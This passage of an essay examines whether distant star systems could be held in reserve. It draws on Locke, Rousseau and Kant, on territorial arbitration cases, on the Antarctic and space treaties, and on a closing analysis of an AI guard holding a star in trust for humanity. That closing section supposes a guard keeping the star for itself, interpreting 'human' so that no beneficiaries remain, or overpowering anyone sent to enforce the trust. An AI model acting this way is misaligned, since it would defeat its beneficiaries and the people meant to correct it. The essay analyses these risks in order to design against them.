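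Nozick blocked the argument by weakening the requirement. Under his version, others may lose the chance to own a thing as long as losing the freedom to use it doesn't leave them worse off overall. A reserve that bars all use could violate even this weaker rule if the holder didn't compensate people who were able to reach the stars, though people who could never have got there would have lost nothing.

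Scholars disagree about whether Locke meant this as a requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeremy Waldron thinks Locke was only describing the abundance of early times, since a strict requirement would forbid people from taking food during a shortage. Gopal Sreenivasan thinks others must have enough opportunity to secure their own survival, which they could have without owning a star.

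*Locke and Nozick on the Justification of Property* discusses what gives an owner the right to restrict people who are not yet born. This right may be easier to justify for a reserve than for a settlement, because almost all the fuel would still be there for people born a million years from now, provided that the holder counts them among the beneficiaries.

Locke also described a way to keep land unenclosed without working it. Some English land stayed common by agreement, and no commoner could fence off part of it without the others' consent. Governments could agree to leave the stars common in the same way. But Locke added that such land belonged jointly to one country or parish, not to all mankind, so such an agreement would not bind outsiders.

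### Rousseau: no ownership by ceremony

In *On the Origin of the Inequality of Mankind* (1754), Rousseau blamed crimes, wars and murders on the first man who fenced off a piece of ground, called it his and found people willing to believe him. But in *The Social Contract* (1762), he wanted the political community to protect its members' goods. Hasan (2023), in *Property and Possession*, looks for a coherent theory behind these remarks and argues that Rousseau takes a nuanced position in *The Social Contract* on whether property rights are natural or conventional.

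The chapter of *The Social Contract* called *Real Property* sets three conditions for a right of first occupancy:

1. Nobody yet inhabits the land.
2. The occupier takes only as much as they need for subsistence.
3. The occupier takes possession by labour and cultivation, not by an empty ceremony.

Rousseau's example of claiming land by ceremony is that of the Spanish explorer Vasco Núñez de Balboa, who stood on a shore and claimed the South Sea, now the Pacific, and all of South America for the crown of Castile. If that were enough, Rousseau wrote, the king could have taken possession of "the whole universe" from his apartment and afterwards excluded what other princes already had. He meant this to be absurd, but a government that announced a claim to every reachable galaxy would be doing much the same thing.

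The untouched planetary system meets Rousseau's first condition, since it is uninhabited as far as anyone can tell. It does not meet his third, which requires taking possession by labour and cultivation rather than by empty ceremony. Guarding the system is more than a ceremony, but it isn't cultivation, and Rousseau denied that the strength to drive people off gives anyone a right to keep them away.

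The condition about need is harder to apply. The tiny fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth already supports eight billion people, so nobody alive needs a second star for subsistence. Future people might, but how many stars they need depends on how many people there will be, which the beneficiaries have yet to decide. To prove that anyone needs the reserve, the holder would have to know what it is for.

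These conditions apply only "in default of a legal title". Rousseau thought a political community could turn mere possession into a true right, and that owners would then hold their land as "depositaries of the public good", subject to the community's higher claim. Their role resembles that of someone who holds resources for beneficiaries. He also allowed for people who unite before they own anything, then occupy enough land for everyone and share or divide it. An agreement about the stars made before the first launch would follow that pattern.

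However, Rousseau gave the state only the right of the first occupier against outsiders. Humanity could settle its members' competing claims by law, but a rival civilisation could still object that humanity had neither needed the stars nor worked them.

### Kant: possession at a distance

Kant, in *The Science of Right* (1797), distinguished physical possession, which is holding a thing, from intelligible possession, which is a right to it that doesn't depend on where it is. Anyone who wrenches an apple out of your hand wrongs you by interfering with your body, whether or not you own the apple. You own it only if someone would also wrong you by taking it after you had put it down and walked away. Kant argued that requiring owners to stay on their land would either abolish property in land or require people to be in two places at once, so by his reasoning distance doesn't prevent anyone from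 owning a star.

Kant also rejected any rule that would keep usable things ownerless for ever, because it would put them "out of all possibility of use". A reserve with a working procedure for release only postpones use, but a guard that has lost contact with everyone who could authorise release comes much closer to what Kant ruled out.

Later in the *Science of Right*, he divided the process of acquiring an unowned thing into three steps:

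1. The taker gets physical control of it.
2. The taker declares it theirs and forbids others to use it.
3. The idea of a common will, shared by everyone, obliges others to respect what the taker has done.

Kant did not count labour among the steps in acquiring property. He regarded building, farming and draining only as signs that someone has taken possession, and noted that other signs "cost less trouble". He thought people believed in the labour theory because they unconsciously treated things as persons, as if a field could owe something to whoever ploughed it.

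According to Kant, a claim to land extends as far as the claimant can defend it. A coastal state therefore controls the sea within range of its cannon, but the open sea beyond stays free because nobody can occupy a site there. A machine guarding a Sun-like star from the Earth's orbital distance would see a ship at Neptune's distance about four hours late and might still stop it, but it would see a ship at the next star years late. By this standard, the machine's owner could claim that system but not its neighbours, and an announcement from Earth would not establish a claim without a machine there to defend it.

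This makes Kant's view less favourable to minimal claims than it first appears. A small guard can support a claim to a whole planetary system only if defenders have a large advantage. Otherwise, the holder has to build up defences, which uses up the reserve.

Kant gave an example very close to a reserve. Two neighbouring states may leave a strip of land between them unused, and it belongs to both because both use it to stay apart. They benefit from controlling the strip without taking anything from it. Two powers in space could hold the stars between their territories in the same way.

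### Provisional until others agree

Declaring a star one's own gives everyone else a new duty. In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) asks how one person could impose this duty on others without subjecting them to that person's choice. Kant's answer was that only a will that includes everyone, expressed in public laws and backed by the power to enforce them, can create such a duty conclusively.

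Kant called possession provisional until such laws exist. The possessor may defend it, because a demand that they leave is as one-sided as their own claim. In return, possessors must respect other people's possessions and be ready to enter a common legal order. They may compel anyone they have a dispute with to enter it with them. Once the others agree to establish that order, the temporary permission ends and its laws decide who owns what. As long as they refuse, the provisional claim has the full effect of a guaranteed one.

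Kant's account fits a reserve better than anything in Locke or Rousseau. The holder needs neither labour nor a permanent human presence, and can let a wider group decide later who owns the star and what it is for. But the holder can't bind the rest of the world alone. A company that posts guards throughout the Galaxy before anyone else has at most a provisional claim, and refusing to join a common legal order would undermine even that.

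Confirmation could take a very long time. Kant wrote that acquisition remains provisional unless the original contract extends to the whole human race. He also connected the need for a community to the shape of the Earth. People cannot avoid each other on a globe, but on an infinite plain they could have scattered so widely that they never had to deal with one another.

Nearby stars resemble the globe, because rivals there can reach each other, while galaxy clusters that cosmic expansion has separated resemble the plain. Once no outsider can arrive, a holder no longer needs a right against outsiders. Kant held that a person alone on the Earth could own nothing, since property is a relation between people. The hardest cases are galaxies that a rival fleet can still reach, but where a legal judgment would take millions of years to arrive.

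### "Waste" land and absent claimants

Many of Locke's examples of waste land came from America. He valued the benefit from an American acre at less than a thousandth of that from an equally fertile English one, and argued that large tracts still lay in common because their inhabitants had not adopted money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tully and Barbara Arneil point out that this was convenient for colonists. In Locke's view, Native Americans owned the animals they caught but not their hunting grounds, which were vacant. He was involved in colonial affairs, and David Armitage argues that he was revising the constitution of the Carolina colony while drafting his chapter on property. Mark Goldie cautions that English politics remained his main concern. Whatever his motives, the doctrine let newcomers define use by their own way of life and conclude that nobody was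 using the land.

Kant held that hunters, herders and farmers may each use their own land as they choose. Some people defended colonies on the grounds that nature abhors a vacuum and large regions would otherwise have stayed empty. Kant rejected this argument as a "flimsy veil of injustice". He also denied that people who choose to move next to others may force them into a legal union. Humans who sent guards to the edge of alien territory would be choosing to move next to others, so they could not use Kant's argument to impose their laws there.

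Taking an empty planetary system, unlike taking inhabited land, expels nobody, but a system that looks empty may already belong to someone. Sleeping civilisations of the kind that Sandberg and colleagues imagine would leave most of their stars alone, and under Locke's rule their galaxies would count as waste. A civilisation that arrived later could say the same about a human reserve, and holders who had taken its stars because nobody was using them would have no good reply. If they want others to respect what they hold but do not use, they have to look for earlier claimants first and withdraw if they find one.

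People not yet born can neither take possession nor object, so a rule that rewards whoever acts first always works against them. They can't consent to a common legal order either, even if everyone alive does.

Letting every possible absent claimant block a claim would be too strict, because nobody could then hold anything. Kant likewise denied that anyone may stop others from taking possession just to keep land ownerless for ever. But uncertainty about absent claimants favours claims that the holder can give back. If someone with a better claim appears after a million years, a holder who posted only a small guard can hand over a Sun-like star with nearly all the fuel it had when claimed, but one who took the star apart cannot restore what depended on its light.

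## How law treats claims that are not used

Between 1928 and 1933, international tribunals decided who owned three remote territories where the claimants had done very little, so they had to rule on how much an owner must do to a place. Later treaties on Antarctica, the deep seabed and satellite orbits aimed instead to stop states from grabbing or hoarding things that others might want later. No court has ruled on who owns a star, so the applications to space below are this report's inferences unless credited to a named author.

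### Three remote territories

Palmas, also called Miangas, is a small inhabited island about halfway between Mindanao in the Philippines and the nearest islands of what was then the Dutch East Indies. Spanish sailors may have seen it in 1526. In 1898 Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States, and the treaty boundary enclosed Palmas. When an American general visited the island in 1906, he learned that the Netherlands considered it Dutch. The United States argued that Spain had owned Palmas by discovery, and that nobody had to prove Spain had ever governed it.

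The Swiss jurist Max Huber, the only arbitrator, ruled for the Netherlands. In his award, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928), he started from the principle that Spain could not cede more than it had. Discovery gave Spain at most an "inchoate" title, an incomplete right that a state must complete within a reasonable time by taking charge of the place, and Spain never did. According to the court's summary, *Island of Palmas (or Miangas)*, Dutch authority was so well established by 1906 that it outweighed a claim based on a distant discovery or on geographical position alone.

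One of Huber's remarks counts against relying on guards alone to hold a claim. He wrote that sovereignty "cannot limit itself to its negative side", meaning keeping other states out. A state that excludes others must also protect their rights and their citizens inside the territory, so it has to govern there, whereas a guard at a star only keeps others out. But an empty planetary system contains nobody to protect. Huber also accepted that a state cannot act everywhere at every moment, and that how much it must do depends partly on whether anyone lives in the territory.

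Clipperton is an uninhabited atoll in the Pacific, southwest of Mexico. The French navy claimed it in November 1858. According to Quimbee's *Sovereignty Over Clipperton Island (France v. Mexico)*, the navy left no sign of sovereignty there. France then did almost nothing with the island for 39 years. In December 1897 a Mexican ship arrived and raised the Mexican flag, and France reminded Mexico of French rights to the island. The two governments asked the King of Italy to decide, and in 1931 he ruled for France. The headnotes in *Sentence arbitrale au sujet du différend entre la France et le Mexique* (1933) summarise his reasoning. A state must actually take possession, but where nobody lives, appearing there unopposed can be enough. It must make its claim public but need not notify other governments, and it does not lose the territory by neglecting it afterwards.

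In July 1931 Norway proclaimed that it had occupied part of Greenland's east coast, and Denmark sued two days later. The Danes had long had colonies on the west coast but very few settlements on the east, and no European had landed in the disputed area before 1822. Much of Denmark's evidence was documentary, including a 1776 trade law that applied throughout Greenland, licences for mining and telegraph lines, and many treaties in which other states, including Norway, had agreed to exclude Greenland from the terms. In *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), the Permanent Court of International Justice required a claimant to show both an intention to rule and some exercise of authority. It considered Denmark's acts sufficient because the land was Arctic and hard to reach, and because no other state had claimed it. In the century before the missionary Hans Egede founded new colonies in 1721,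 the joint kings of Denmark and Norway had no permanent contact with Greenland and exercised no authority there. The court called the kings' claims in that period mere pretensions, but held that the claims survived because nobody made a competing one.

A minimal claim therefore had to include a public statement that the state meant to rule the place, and at least one real act there or about it. The place could not already belong to another state. How much the claimant had to do depended on how remote and empty the territory was, and above all on whether a rival had done more. None of the three rulings required the winner to use up or alter anything.

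By these standards, a government that sent one guard to a lifeless planetary system, published its claim and passed a law against mining there would have had a good case. Its claim to neighbouring systems would have been weak if it rested only on their being close. Denmark won its claim to all of Greenland with only a few colonies there, but its laws applied to the whole island and nobody else had claimed the rest.

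The Greenland case also suggests that letting foreigners into a reserve could give their state a basis for a claim. In 1863 Denmark licensed an Englishman, J. W. Tayler, to trade, hunt and mine on the east coast. The licence placed any station he built under Danish sovereignty, so that Britain could not base a claim on it. A holder who admitted foreign scientists or miners would need a similar clause.

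All three rulings also depended on claimants being able to respond to each other. France and Denmark both objected when a rival appeared. If a guard were 100 light years from its owner, the owner would learn of a rival's arrival a century late, and an objection would take another century to reach the rival. By then the rival might have a functioning society to present as evidence in court.

### The Antarctic freeze

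By the 1950s, seven states had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the seven but reserved the right to make their own claims. Under the old rulings, each state had a reason to build more stations than the others, because a court might one day compare their activity there.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 removed that reason without deciding who was right. Under Article IV, each party keeps any existing claim and may still refuse to recognise the claims of others. Nothing done while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no party may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Kant's provisional possession has a similar effect, but he expected the parties to move on to a common legal order, whereas the treaty sets no deadline for settling the claims.

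The freeze has worked well since it took effect in 1961. The parties can inspect each other's stations at any time. When Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, the fighting stayed north of 60° south, where the treaty area begins. The parties later agreed to ban mining. The ban took effect in 1998, and they can review it at a special conference from 2048. Claimant states still maintain stations and issue Antarctic postage stamps, probably in case the treaty ends.

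Antarctica was an easy case, however. Universe Today's *The Moon Is Useless, So Let's Preserve It* points out that such places are easy to turn into nature reserves because businesses have little interest in them. Businesses have little interest in distant stars today either, which is a reason to agree on a freeze before anyone can reach them. Under a clause like Article IV, a country would gain no legal advantage by rushing guards to a thousand stars. But it would still gain physical control of them, which has never mattered in Antarctica because no party has had enough force there.

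### Reserved areas on the seabed

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention governs mining of the seabed beyond national waters, where potato-sized lumps of rock contain nickel, cobalt and other metals. Its drafters feared that a few rich countries would take the best sites before poorer ones could afford to mine, so they adopted a version of the rule that one party divides and the other chooses.

A company or state that wants a seabed mining site must propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value, and hand over its survey data. The International Seabed Authority then reserves one part for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise, and the applicant gets the other. Because the Authority chooses, an applicant would expect to get the less valuable part of an unequal division, so it does best to divide the area equally.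 Later rules let applicants for some kinds of deposit offer a share in the business instead of a reserved area.

The method created a bank of surveyed sites at the applicants' expense, but it has not clearly enriched the countries it was meant for. By 2025 the Enterprise had mined nothing. Nauru and Tonga had sponsored exploration in reserved areas, but a Canadian firm owned the companies that did the work. The rules also do not bind states that did not join. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, by the astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra, explains that some states refused to join partly because they did not want to give the Authority powers that would otherwise be theirs. The United States is one of them, and in April 2025 its government ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law.

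Applied to space, the rule would require anyone who wanted to settle one planetary system to survey two and give up the other. This would reserve one system for each one settled, without people first having to agree on a total. But "equal estimated value" would be harder to judge than on the seabed, where everyone knows that the value lies in the metal. Two stars might be equal in fuel while only one had a planet with an ocean, and beneficiaries who had not decided what they wanted could not tell whether the division was fair.

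### Use it or lose it

Satellites must share a limited range of radio frequencies, and those that stay above one spot on the equator must also share a single ring of positions. States file their plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and earlier filings generally take priority. Because a filing costs far less than a satellite, some states filed for positions they had no plans to fill. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 positions. After protests, it gave up most of them and leased others to foreign operators.

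The ITU cancels a filing unless the state brings it into use within seven years. For a geostationary satellite, this means keeping a suitable satellite in position for 90 days in a row. Because a single launch would be too easy a test for a constellation of thousands, governments added milestones in 2019. An operator must deploy 10% of the constellation within two years after the seven-year limit, half within five and all within seven. An operator that falls behind must shrink its filing to match what it has launched.

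These rules return unused frequencies to other operators, but they do not deter speculative filing. Between 2017 and 2022, states filed for more than a million satellites, far more than anyone is likely to launch. Some operators have also moved one satellite between several orbital positions to keep several filings valid, so the rules work much better against permanent inactivity than against token use.

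A reserve would fail any such test, since its holder means to leave the star idle and keep others from using it. Legislators who wanted to allow reserves but prevent hoarding could instead set regular deadlines for the holder to show that the guard still worked and that the beneficiaries could still order a release. A holder who failed to show this would lose the claim.

Even that test would need much longer deadlines. If a guard leaves on the day of filing at 99% of light speed and its report must reach Earth within seven years, it can travel at most 3.5 light years, and the nearest star is 4.2 light years away. Within 14 years, the deadline for a satellite operator to finish its constellation, guards could report from only two stellar systems, Alpha Centauri and Barnard's Star. No report would ever arrive from beyond about half of the maximum distance a probe can reach, so every claim there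 would lapse.

### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves possible

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space by the methods that had worked for France and Denmark. Under Article II, space is "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by use or occupation, or by any other means. A government that reached an empty star first, published its claim and passed laws about it would gain no title to the star. Haqq-Misra argues in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that the rule covers other stars as fully as the Moon, because the treaty makes no distinction between regions of space.

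States can extend their power to other stars through the machines and people they send. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps ownership of its machines, including objects "constructed on a celestial body". A guard machine that rebuilt itself from local rock would therefore probably still belong to the state that launched it. Read literally, the article might let a state own an entire asteroid belt by turning it into machinery, but that looks like appropriation by use, which Article II forbids.

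Several other articles would prevent the guard from doing its job:

- Article I gives every state free access to all areas of celestial bodies. A guard exists to deny access.
- Article IV requires that states use celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes. Haqq-Misra notes that, read strictly, it would keep all weapons off interstellar missions, and that nobody has established whether defensive weapons could count as necessary equipment. The strictest wording concerns the Moon and other celestial bodies, so a guard in open space with no weapons of mass destruction might be lawful.
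- Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and they must supervise them continuously. Nobody can continuously supervise a machine whose reports are ten years old.
- Article VII makes the launching state liable for damage, which could include a foreign probe that the guard destroyed.
- Article XI calls for states to disclose the location of their activities as far as is feasible. A small guard may have to hide to survive.
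- Article XII opens stations and equipment to inspectors from other states that allow the same in return. A guard that turned back every visitor would be turning back inspectors too.

Haqq-Misra also describes a "celestial subjectivity model", in which "outer space" means whatever lies beyond one's home planet. Settlers could then govern the planet they lived on without breaching Article II. This interpretation would not help people who hold an empty planet in reserve, because nobody lives there.

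### Mined ore and safety zones

States disagree about whether Article II also covers extracted material. Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková (2026), in *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*, trace the dispute to a 2015 American law. The law promotes the right of American citizens to recover space resources commercially but disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed its own law in 2017. In April 2020 an American executive order rejected the view that space is a global commons, and in October the United States and its partners announced the Artemis Accords, which treat mining as compatible with the treaty.

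Other governments wanted international rules. Belgium and Greece proposed a United Nations working group on space resources, but some delegations replied that existing law was sufficient and that it could hold back innovation. A UN committee approved the group in 2021. The working group's members have drawn on "building blocks" that an independent group in The Hague adopted in 2019.

If the American interpretation prevails, the law will favour extracting material over leaving it in place. A company would own ice it had extracted, but not ice it was only guarding underground. Anyone who wanted a legally secure reserve would have to extract and stockpile the material, even if the beneficiaries might have preferred to leave the place as it was.

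Safety zones offer slightly more to a holder who wants to leave resources unused. Under the Artemis Accords, a state can announce an area around its operations where others should coordinate with it to avoid harmful interference. The zone should be no larger than the operation needs, should end when the operation does, and must respect free access. A guard's owner might call guarding an operation, but the zone would then cover only the area where visitors could interfere with the guard, which is far smaller than a planetary system. A dormant probe has hardly any operation to protect. Critics worry that states could keep renewing zones until they amounted to territory. A holder could try this, but it would be using the zone for a purpose the accords exclude.

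### American policy in 2026

On 3 November 2026, President Trump issued *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (The White House, 2026). It declares the solar system and everything beyond it to be "the province of all humans", open to American citizens for exploration, development, use and a permanent presence, consistent with the country's international obligations. Cowing (2026), who reprints the full text in *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation*, doubts that these words add anything to treaties that have existed for decades.

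The proclamation asserts no American sovereignty and accepts the existing treaties, so it is not a claim to the stars. Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*, points out that it also contains no instructions or funding. Smith quotes Scott Pace, a former executive secretary of the National Space Council, who says that calling space the province of all humans does not make it a global commons in law. Haqq-Misra, by contrast, says the Outer Space Treaty declares space a global commons. If space is a commons, the argument against anyone taking a large share without wider consent is stronger. If it is not, states may do whatever the treaties do not forbid, and a state that wants to keep something in reserve has to persuade the others to hold back.

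The proclamation matters for reserves mainly because it presumes that everything is open for development. The United States has firmer plans for the Moon. An executive order in the Federal Register (2025) calls for Americans to return there by 2028 and for the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030.

Salter (2026) argues in *How do we settle the final frontier?* that private settlements fit the treaty better than government ones, because a privately owned community does not extend anyone's sovereignty. States would still have to supervise the community, but Salter says that supervision is not jurisdiction. Article VIII weakens this argument, because a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects and personnel it launches. A private owner also needs somebody to uphold its title, and a state that used its courts and police to keep foreigners off a company's land would come close to appropriating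 the land itself. The argument is weaker still for an empty reserve, which has no residents who have agreed to the owner's rules.

### Research reserves on the Moon

The closest thing to a real debate about space reserves concerns the far side of the Moon, which is shielded from Earth's radio noise. On 21 July 2026 the Royal Astronomical Society held a debate in Birmingham on whether to protect it for science or also allow business there. The cosmologist Joe Silk argued for preserving it now for research that is still decades away. Nikita Chiu argued that science and commerce could coexist under good governance. *Should Scientists Have Research "Reserves" on the Moon?* (Petersen, 2026) reports that 76% of those attending supported preservation. This is weak evidence of wider opinion, because the debate took place at the society's National Astronomy Meeting (EarthSky, *Should the far side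 of the moon be reserved for science?*, 2026). *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that in November a group of researchers went further and called for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon.

These proposals differ from a reserve in the sense used here because their purpose is already scientific research. Like a reserve, though, they involve forgoing present uses for the sake of discoveries nobody can yet describe. They also show how early competition for sites begins. *The limits of cosmology* (2025) notes that few sites are suitable for lunar telescopes and predicts that somebody will have to allocate some areas to science and others to commerce.

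A limited reserve of this kind already exists. In 1971, the ITU set aside a radio-quiet zone on the far side of the Moon without giving it to anyone. The zone stayed quiet for half a century largely because hardly anyone went there. No one polices it, and its rules cover radio signals, not drilling or dust. Hackaday's *Could Moon Mining Spoil Its Untouched Grandeur And Science Value?* (2024) notes that the rules also do not account for the growing number of satellites, and that the Artemis Accords mainly protect historic objects such as those left by the Apollo missions.

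### Whether an AI could lawfully hold a star system

A state cannot lawfully hold a star system through an AI. It may send and own the machine and use it to study the system, but Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids it to acquire the system, and Article I forbids it to keep others out. A company cannot hold one either, because it needs authorisation from a state, which must ensure that it complies with the treaty. The AI has no separate legal standing. In law it is a space object, and the state that sent or authorised it is responsible for what it does.

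It is less certain that the prohibition would stop anyone. Haqq-Misra points out that a state bound by a treaty can obey it, withdraw from it or ignore it. Withdrawal from the Outer Space Treaty takes a year's notice. The prohibition may bind even states that leave, because most lawyers regard the treaty as part of customary law, but no court could enforce it at another star. The law is easiest to enforce before launch, while a government still has power over the builders, their money and their factories. Governments could refuse to license any probe able to exclude others, without needing a new rule about who owns the stars.

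A reserve with no owner fits existing law better, since nobody would be appropriating anything. Haqq-Misra extends an earlier proposal for wilderness parks on Mars to "interstellar parks", whole planetary systems that states would designate as wilderness, with little or no exploration on site. But the lack of an owner would not keep others out, since Huber observed that any state may act on the high seas or in land that belongs to no state. States would have to agree to give up their freedom of access, and the agreement would not bind states that did not join.

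The parties could also appoint a machine as a common guard. Article II forbids national appropriation, so a machine that acted for all the parties and could not favour any of them would arguably comply. It would still need permission to turn ships away and rules on the use of force. The parties might provide both by amending the treaty or adopting a new one, but Haqq-Misra expects spacefaring states to resist new international authorities and stay out of new space treaties. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which would have made the Moon the "common heritage of mankind" and required states to share its resources fairly, has no party able to launch its own spacecraft. This counts against Forethought's hope of adding a clause about the stars to a new treaty, though an agreement only to hold back would demand less of states than one that required sharing.

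An ownerless reserve therefore has the better legal prospects, provided that governments create it before anyone has much to gain by refusing. The Antarctic model suits it best. States would keep whatever claims they thought they had, no guard or landing would strengthen those claims, and inspectors could examine every probe before launch. However, the model cannot provide continuing oversight. The Antarctic parties meet regularly and can visit each other's stations, but parties to an agreement about distant galaxies could not inspect the guards after launch and, in most cases, could not find out whether they had worked as agreed.

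## Whether an AI can hold a claim open for humans

Nobody could inspect the guards around distant galaxies, so the beneficiaries would depend on the machines themselves and on the orders that reached them. Put as five premises, in an original formulation, the claim that an AI can hold a star for humans runs:

1. The AI holds the star for a beneficiary and not for itself.
2. Somebody can identify the beneficiary when the time comes.
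3. The beneficiary, or a representative, can give a valid instruction.
4. The instruction reaches the AI.
5. The AI obeys.

The holder will release the reserve as instructed only if all five premises are true, so f, the chance of a faithful release, is the chance that they are all true together. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, f is 0.9⁵, or 59%. This is too low in the earlier example, where nature destroys 1% of the reserve and there is an 80% chance that no rival takes it, because holding beats choosing now only if f is above 63%. Each premise would have to be about 91% likely to reach that threshold.

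### Holding for somebody else

Someone can possess a thing without owning it, as a cloakroom attendant possesses your coat. The Roman jurist Paul said that people must themselves intend to possess a thing, but can use somebody else's body to take hold of it. On this account, a government could possess a star through an AI, if the law allowed it to possess a star at all. People who don't exist yet can't intend anything, so no AI could possess a star for them in this way. Similarly, a legal agent's authority normally ends when the person it acts for dies.

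Roman law also held that someone who holds a thing on another's behalf can't become its owner just by changing their mind. Under that rule, an AI that decided after a thousand years to keep the star would gain no right to it.

A trust suits a reserve better, because a trustee can hold property for people who aren't born yet. Grandparents often set up trusts for future grandchildren, and a court can appoint someone to represent the unborn. The rules against self-dealing are strict. In the English case of *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee renewed it for himself, and the court made him hold the new lease for the child. By the same reasoning, an AI couldn't keep a galaxy for itself on the grounds that its beneficiaries could never have reached it.

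Most legal systems that recognise private trusts have limited how long a trust can tie up property, so that dead owners don't control it for ever. The traditional English rule let a trust last until 21 years after the death of somebody alive when it began, and since 2010 the limit for most new English trusts has been 125 years. South Dakota abolished its limit in 1983. A guard that left today at 99% of light speed would travel about 124 light years in 125 years, so for almost every star in reach, a new English trust would end before the guard arrived.

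Charitable trusts can last indefinitely, but they need a charitable purpose. In 1804 an English court considered a woman's will that left money to the Bishop of Durham for whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he thought best. The trust failed because its purpose was too vague for a court to enforce, and the money went to her relatives. A reserve whose purpose is "whatever humanity later decides" has much the same defect.

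Trusts meant to last for generations have a mixed record. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to lend out and invest for 200 years, and the two funds held several million dollars in total at the end. The London merchant Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to grow until all his sons and grandsons then living had died. By the time his heirs received it in the 1850s, lawsuits and poor management had used up most of the growth. Courts oversaw both funds, and neither had to last more than about 200 years, while a claim on cosmic resources might have to be held for a million.

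### A trustee stronger than any court

A trustee has to be a person or organisation that can own property and answer to a court. No country currently gives an AI that status, so a government or company would have to be the trustee and the AI would be its equipment. If the government collapsed or the company went bankrupt, the AI would still be at the star, but nobody would have a legal duty to make it serve the beneficiaries.

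Legislators could make AIs legal persons, as they have done with companies. That would give the beneficiaries somebody to sue, but it would also let the AI own things, which might help it claim the star for itself. Forethought lists working out what rights AIs should have as one of the tasks for improving the long-term future. If guards turn out to be conscious, it might be unjust to require them to hold a galaxy for others for a million years with no share in it.

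Legal personality would not make the AI easier to control. Judges can remove a trustee, order repayment or send somebody to prison only because officers of the court can overpower trustees who refuse. An AI that could defeat every visitor could also defeat those officers. The beneficiaries would still have their rights on paper, but in practice they would have to rely on the AI having been built to honor the trust, or on other machines nearby that could stop it.

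### Who counts as human

Our species is about 300,000 years old, so a million-year reflection would last more than three times as long as humans have existed. By its end, our descendants may have rewritten their genes, merged with machines or copied their minds into computers.

If the guard's orders define humans by biology, they exclude a woman who has moved her mind into a computer and remembers her whole earlier life. If they define humans by descent, they must specify whether an AI that learned to think from human writing counts as a descendant. A list of everybody alive at launch would avoid both problems, but it would exclude all later generations, and eventually everyone on it may be dead. The guard shouldn't interpret the definition alone, since it could keep the star by deciding that no humans were left.

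Copying raises the problem of how to count votes. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that the number and sophistication of digital minds may be doubling about once a year. At that rate, one digital citizen would become 2³³, or 8.6 billion, in 33 years, enough to outvote everyone now alive. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, welcomes the prospect of a digital majority, arguing that giving digital minds political rights would follow the liberal tradition, even though their numbers would eventually let them make nearly all decisions. It is harder to decide how votes should count if a faction makes millions of identical copies of its most loyal member shortly before a vote.

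One remedy is to give each person alive on a fixed date one share, which their children and copies then divide. Nobody could gain votes by copying, but somebody whose family had divided its share 8.6 billion ways would have almost no say. Bostrom, discussing how civilisations might share influence, lists other possible weightings, including one vote per civilisation, one per joule of free energy, and extra votes for those who came first. He warns against choosing whichever seems most appealing to us and insisting on it.

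There is still a good reason to choose a voting rule early. Bostrom observes that self-interested people may choose more fairly while they don't know their own situation. Before anyone knows which groups will copy themselves most, a rule that is fair to all of them might win general support. People could then settle who decides and leave open how the stars will be used. But they might exclude minds whose interests nobody yet takes seriously, much as earlier electorates excluded women.

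### Who may give the order

English law lets adult beneficiaries end a trust early if they all agree and together own all the interests in it. If some beneficiaries may still be unborn, a court must consent on their behalf. More people could always be born, so a reserve for all future people could never end by unanimous agreement. Someone would need authority to speak for the unborn, and whoever held that authority would in effect control the reserve.

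The guard must also distinguish real orders from forgeries. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, would let it do this without judging who is legitimate. But then it would also obey anyone who stole the key or seized the government that held it. A guard that judged legitimacy for itself could refuse a dictator, but could also refuse a lawful government whose policies it disliked.

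Dividing the key among several institutions reduces the risk of theft but makes it easier to lose the ability to give orders. Suppose ten institutions each have an even chance of surviving until the decision. If an order needs six of them, the chance that enough survive is only 38%. If it needs three, the chance is about 95%, but a thief then has to corrupt only three. Institutions could replace keyholders that failed, as long as the guard heard about each change.

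A release order also can't be recalled once it is sent. If its senders change their minds a day later, the cancellation travels at the same speed and arrives at least a day after the order. They could still cancel the order in time if every guard had been told to wait before acting. A guard in the Milky Way that waited a century would receive any cancellation sent within a hundred years of the order. Guards in distant galaxies would have to wait longer, because the expansion of space widens the gap between two messages as they travel. The gap roughly doubles for a galaxy now 8 billion light years away and grows without limit towards the edge of the reachable universe.

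### How distance affects the decision

A guard at the nearest star could get an answer from people on Earth in about eight and a half years, since a message takes a little over four years each way. A guard in Andromeda would wait five million years. If a ship full of refugees arrived there, the guard would have to decide alone what to do with them. Its makers would have to either give it a rule for every emergency or let it make its own decisions.

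For galaxies outside the Local Group, there is also a last date on which an instruction can leave and still arrive. At the expansion rate that Krauss and Starkman estimated, distances grow by a factor of e, or 2.718, every 17.6 billion years. Measured in today's distances, the region that a message from Earth can reach shrinks at roughly the same rate. The last useful date for a galaxy now D billion light years away is therefore about

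t = 17.6 billion years × ln(16.5 / D).

| Where the guard is | Distance today | Travel time of a message sent now | Last date to send one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 light years | 4.2 years | None |
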